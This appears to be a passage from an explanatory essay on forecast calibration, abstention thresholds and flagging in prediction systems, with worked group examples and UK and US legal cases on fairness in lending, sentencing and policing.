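With q = 0.8, these averages are 0.98 and 0.18. The amount subtracted in both cases is half the answer's Brier score, so a lower Brier score means better decisions on average over all thresholds. Moon notes that proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of such threshold scores.

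In the two-group example, replacing the constant 0.8 with 0.9 for group A and 0.4 for group B improves the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.12. All of the gain comes from thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9. A user with a threshold of 0.95 rejects every answer in either case and gains nothing, so a better average score does not guarantee that a particular user benefits.

Averaging over thresholds also requires weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss gives a threshold of 0.99 about 25 times as much weight as one of 0.5, which is why it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. An evaluator who chooses one score over the other is therefore deciding which users' thresholds matter more.

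U-calibration avoids the weights by using the worst case. A series of forecasts has low U-calibration error if nobody who acted on it, whatever their losses from each kind of mistake, would have done much better by acting on one fixed forecast throughout. This protects users whose losses the forecaster doesn't know, but the standard is modest. In the two-group example, a constant forecast of 0.8 meets it perfectly despite its errors in group B, because 0.8 is the best fixed forecast.

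### One threshold, unequal effects

Abstention can widen the gap between groups even when confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. In the constructed example below, a model gives each answer a confidence of 0.9 or 0.6, and the system withholds every answer below 0.75.

| Group | Right at confidence 0.9 | Right at confidence 0.6 | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
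| Larger | 295 of 300 | 60 of 100 | 89% | 98% |
| Smaller | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50% | 40% |
| Both | 315 of 350 | 90 of 150 | 81% | 90% |

The threshold raises overall accuracy from 81% to 90% but lowers accuracy in the smaller group from 50% to 40%, because the model is most often wrong there when it is most confident. Jones and colleagues showed in 2020 that abstaining can, in practice, magnify differences in accuracy between groups and even lower accuracy in the groups where it was already lowest.

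Calibrating within each group would stop the bad answers, since the smaller group's confidences would become 0.4 and 0.6. But the system would then give that group no answers at all. Lowering the group's threshold does not help if wrong answers and abstentions are as bad for its members as for everyone else, because the extra answers would not be worth having.

The harm of going without an answer may differ between people, however. The rule scores abstaining as 0, which assumes that the person can get help elsewhere. If going without an answer is as bad for someone as losing 0.8 points, answering is better whenever p − (1 − p) × 3 is above −0.8, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.55. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is then worth giving. Calibration data don't show whether a patient has another doctor to ask, so someone has to find out and decide how much that should count.

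### Withholding or flagging

A system can also show an uncertain prediction with a warning instead of withholding it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls withholding "selective abstention" and flagging "selective friction". It compares the two under UK law, using hypothetical cases of a lender and of a judge considering the risk of reoffending. Both approaches use the entropy of the model's prediction as the trigger.

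An entropy threshold also implicitly assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, because entropy is highest when the two outcomes are equally likely. A threshold of 0.81 bits flags every applicant whose chance of default is between 25% and 75%. But if a default costs a lender nine times what a repaid loan earns, the break-even point is a 10% chance of default. The threshold then misses an applicant at 12%, who is a close call, and flags one at 50%, whom the lender should clearly reject.

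Sargeant and colleagues object to withholding uncertain predictions because it creates two classes of applicant. People from groups with sparse credit records are more likely to get such predictions, so they would more often face slower manual review and depend on an individual loan officer's judgment. The officer knows no more than the model about whether the applicant will repay, and no longer sees the model's estimate. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender would have trouble showing that, because less harmful options exist, including recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, and flags.

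They think flags carry less legal risk, but still some. They worry most about applicants whom the model tentatively rates as good risks but whom the lender turns down after seeing the flag. If lenders do this more often to members of some groups, the flag harms the people it was meant to protect. They cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which most human overrides of an algorithm were no better than random or favored groups that were already better off. Their own argument is legal, not experimental, and they call for studies of whether flags lead to different override rates in different groups.

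Firms can also have a legal reason to add a flag, one that has little to do with accuracy. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, certain safeguards apply only to decisions without meaningful human involvement. To avoid these safeguards, a lender might show warnings to staff who approve nearly everything, then claim that people make the decisions.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the score was not the only basis for the decision, and required every report to carry five written warnings. One warning is that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk. The court, rather than the tool's maker, decided how judges should handle the tool's uncertainty, and it set no threshold. Because every report carries the same warnings, judges cannot tell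 from them which scores are the least certain. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more skeptical, since judges have limited means of evaluating the tool and tend to stay close to a number they have already seen.

In the UK, public bodies have to gather evidence themselves before they rely on such a tool. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The ruling did not depend on proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body that buys a prediction tool without asking the supplier about calibration within groups is unlikely to meet the same duty.
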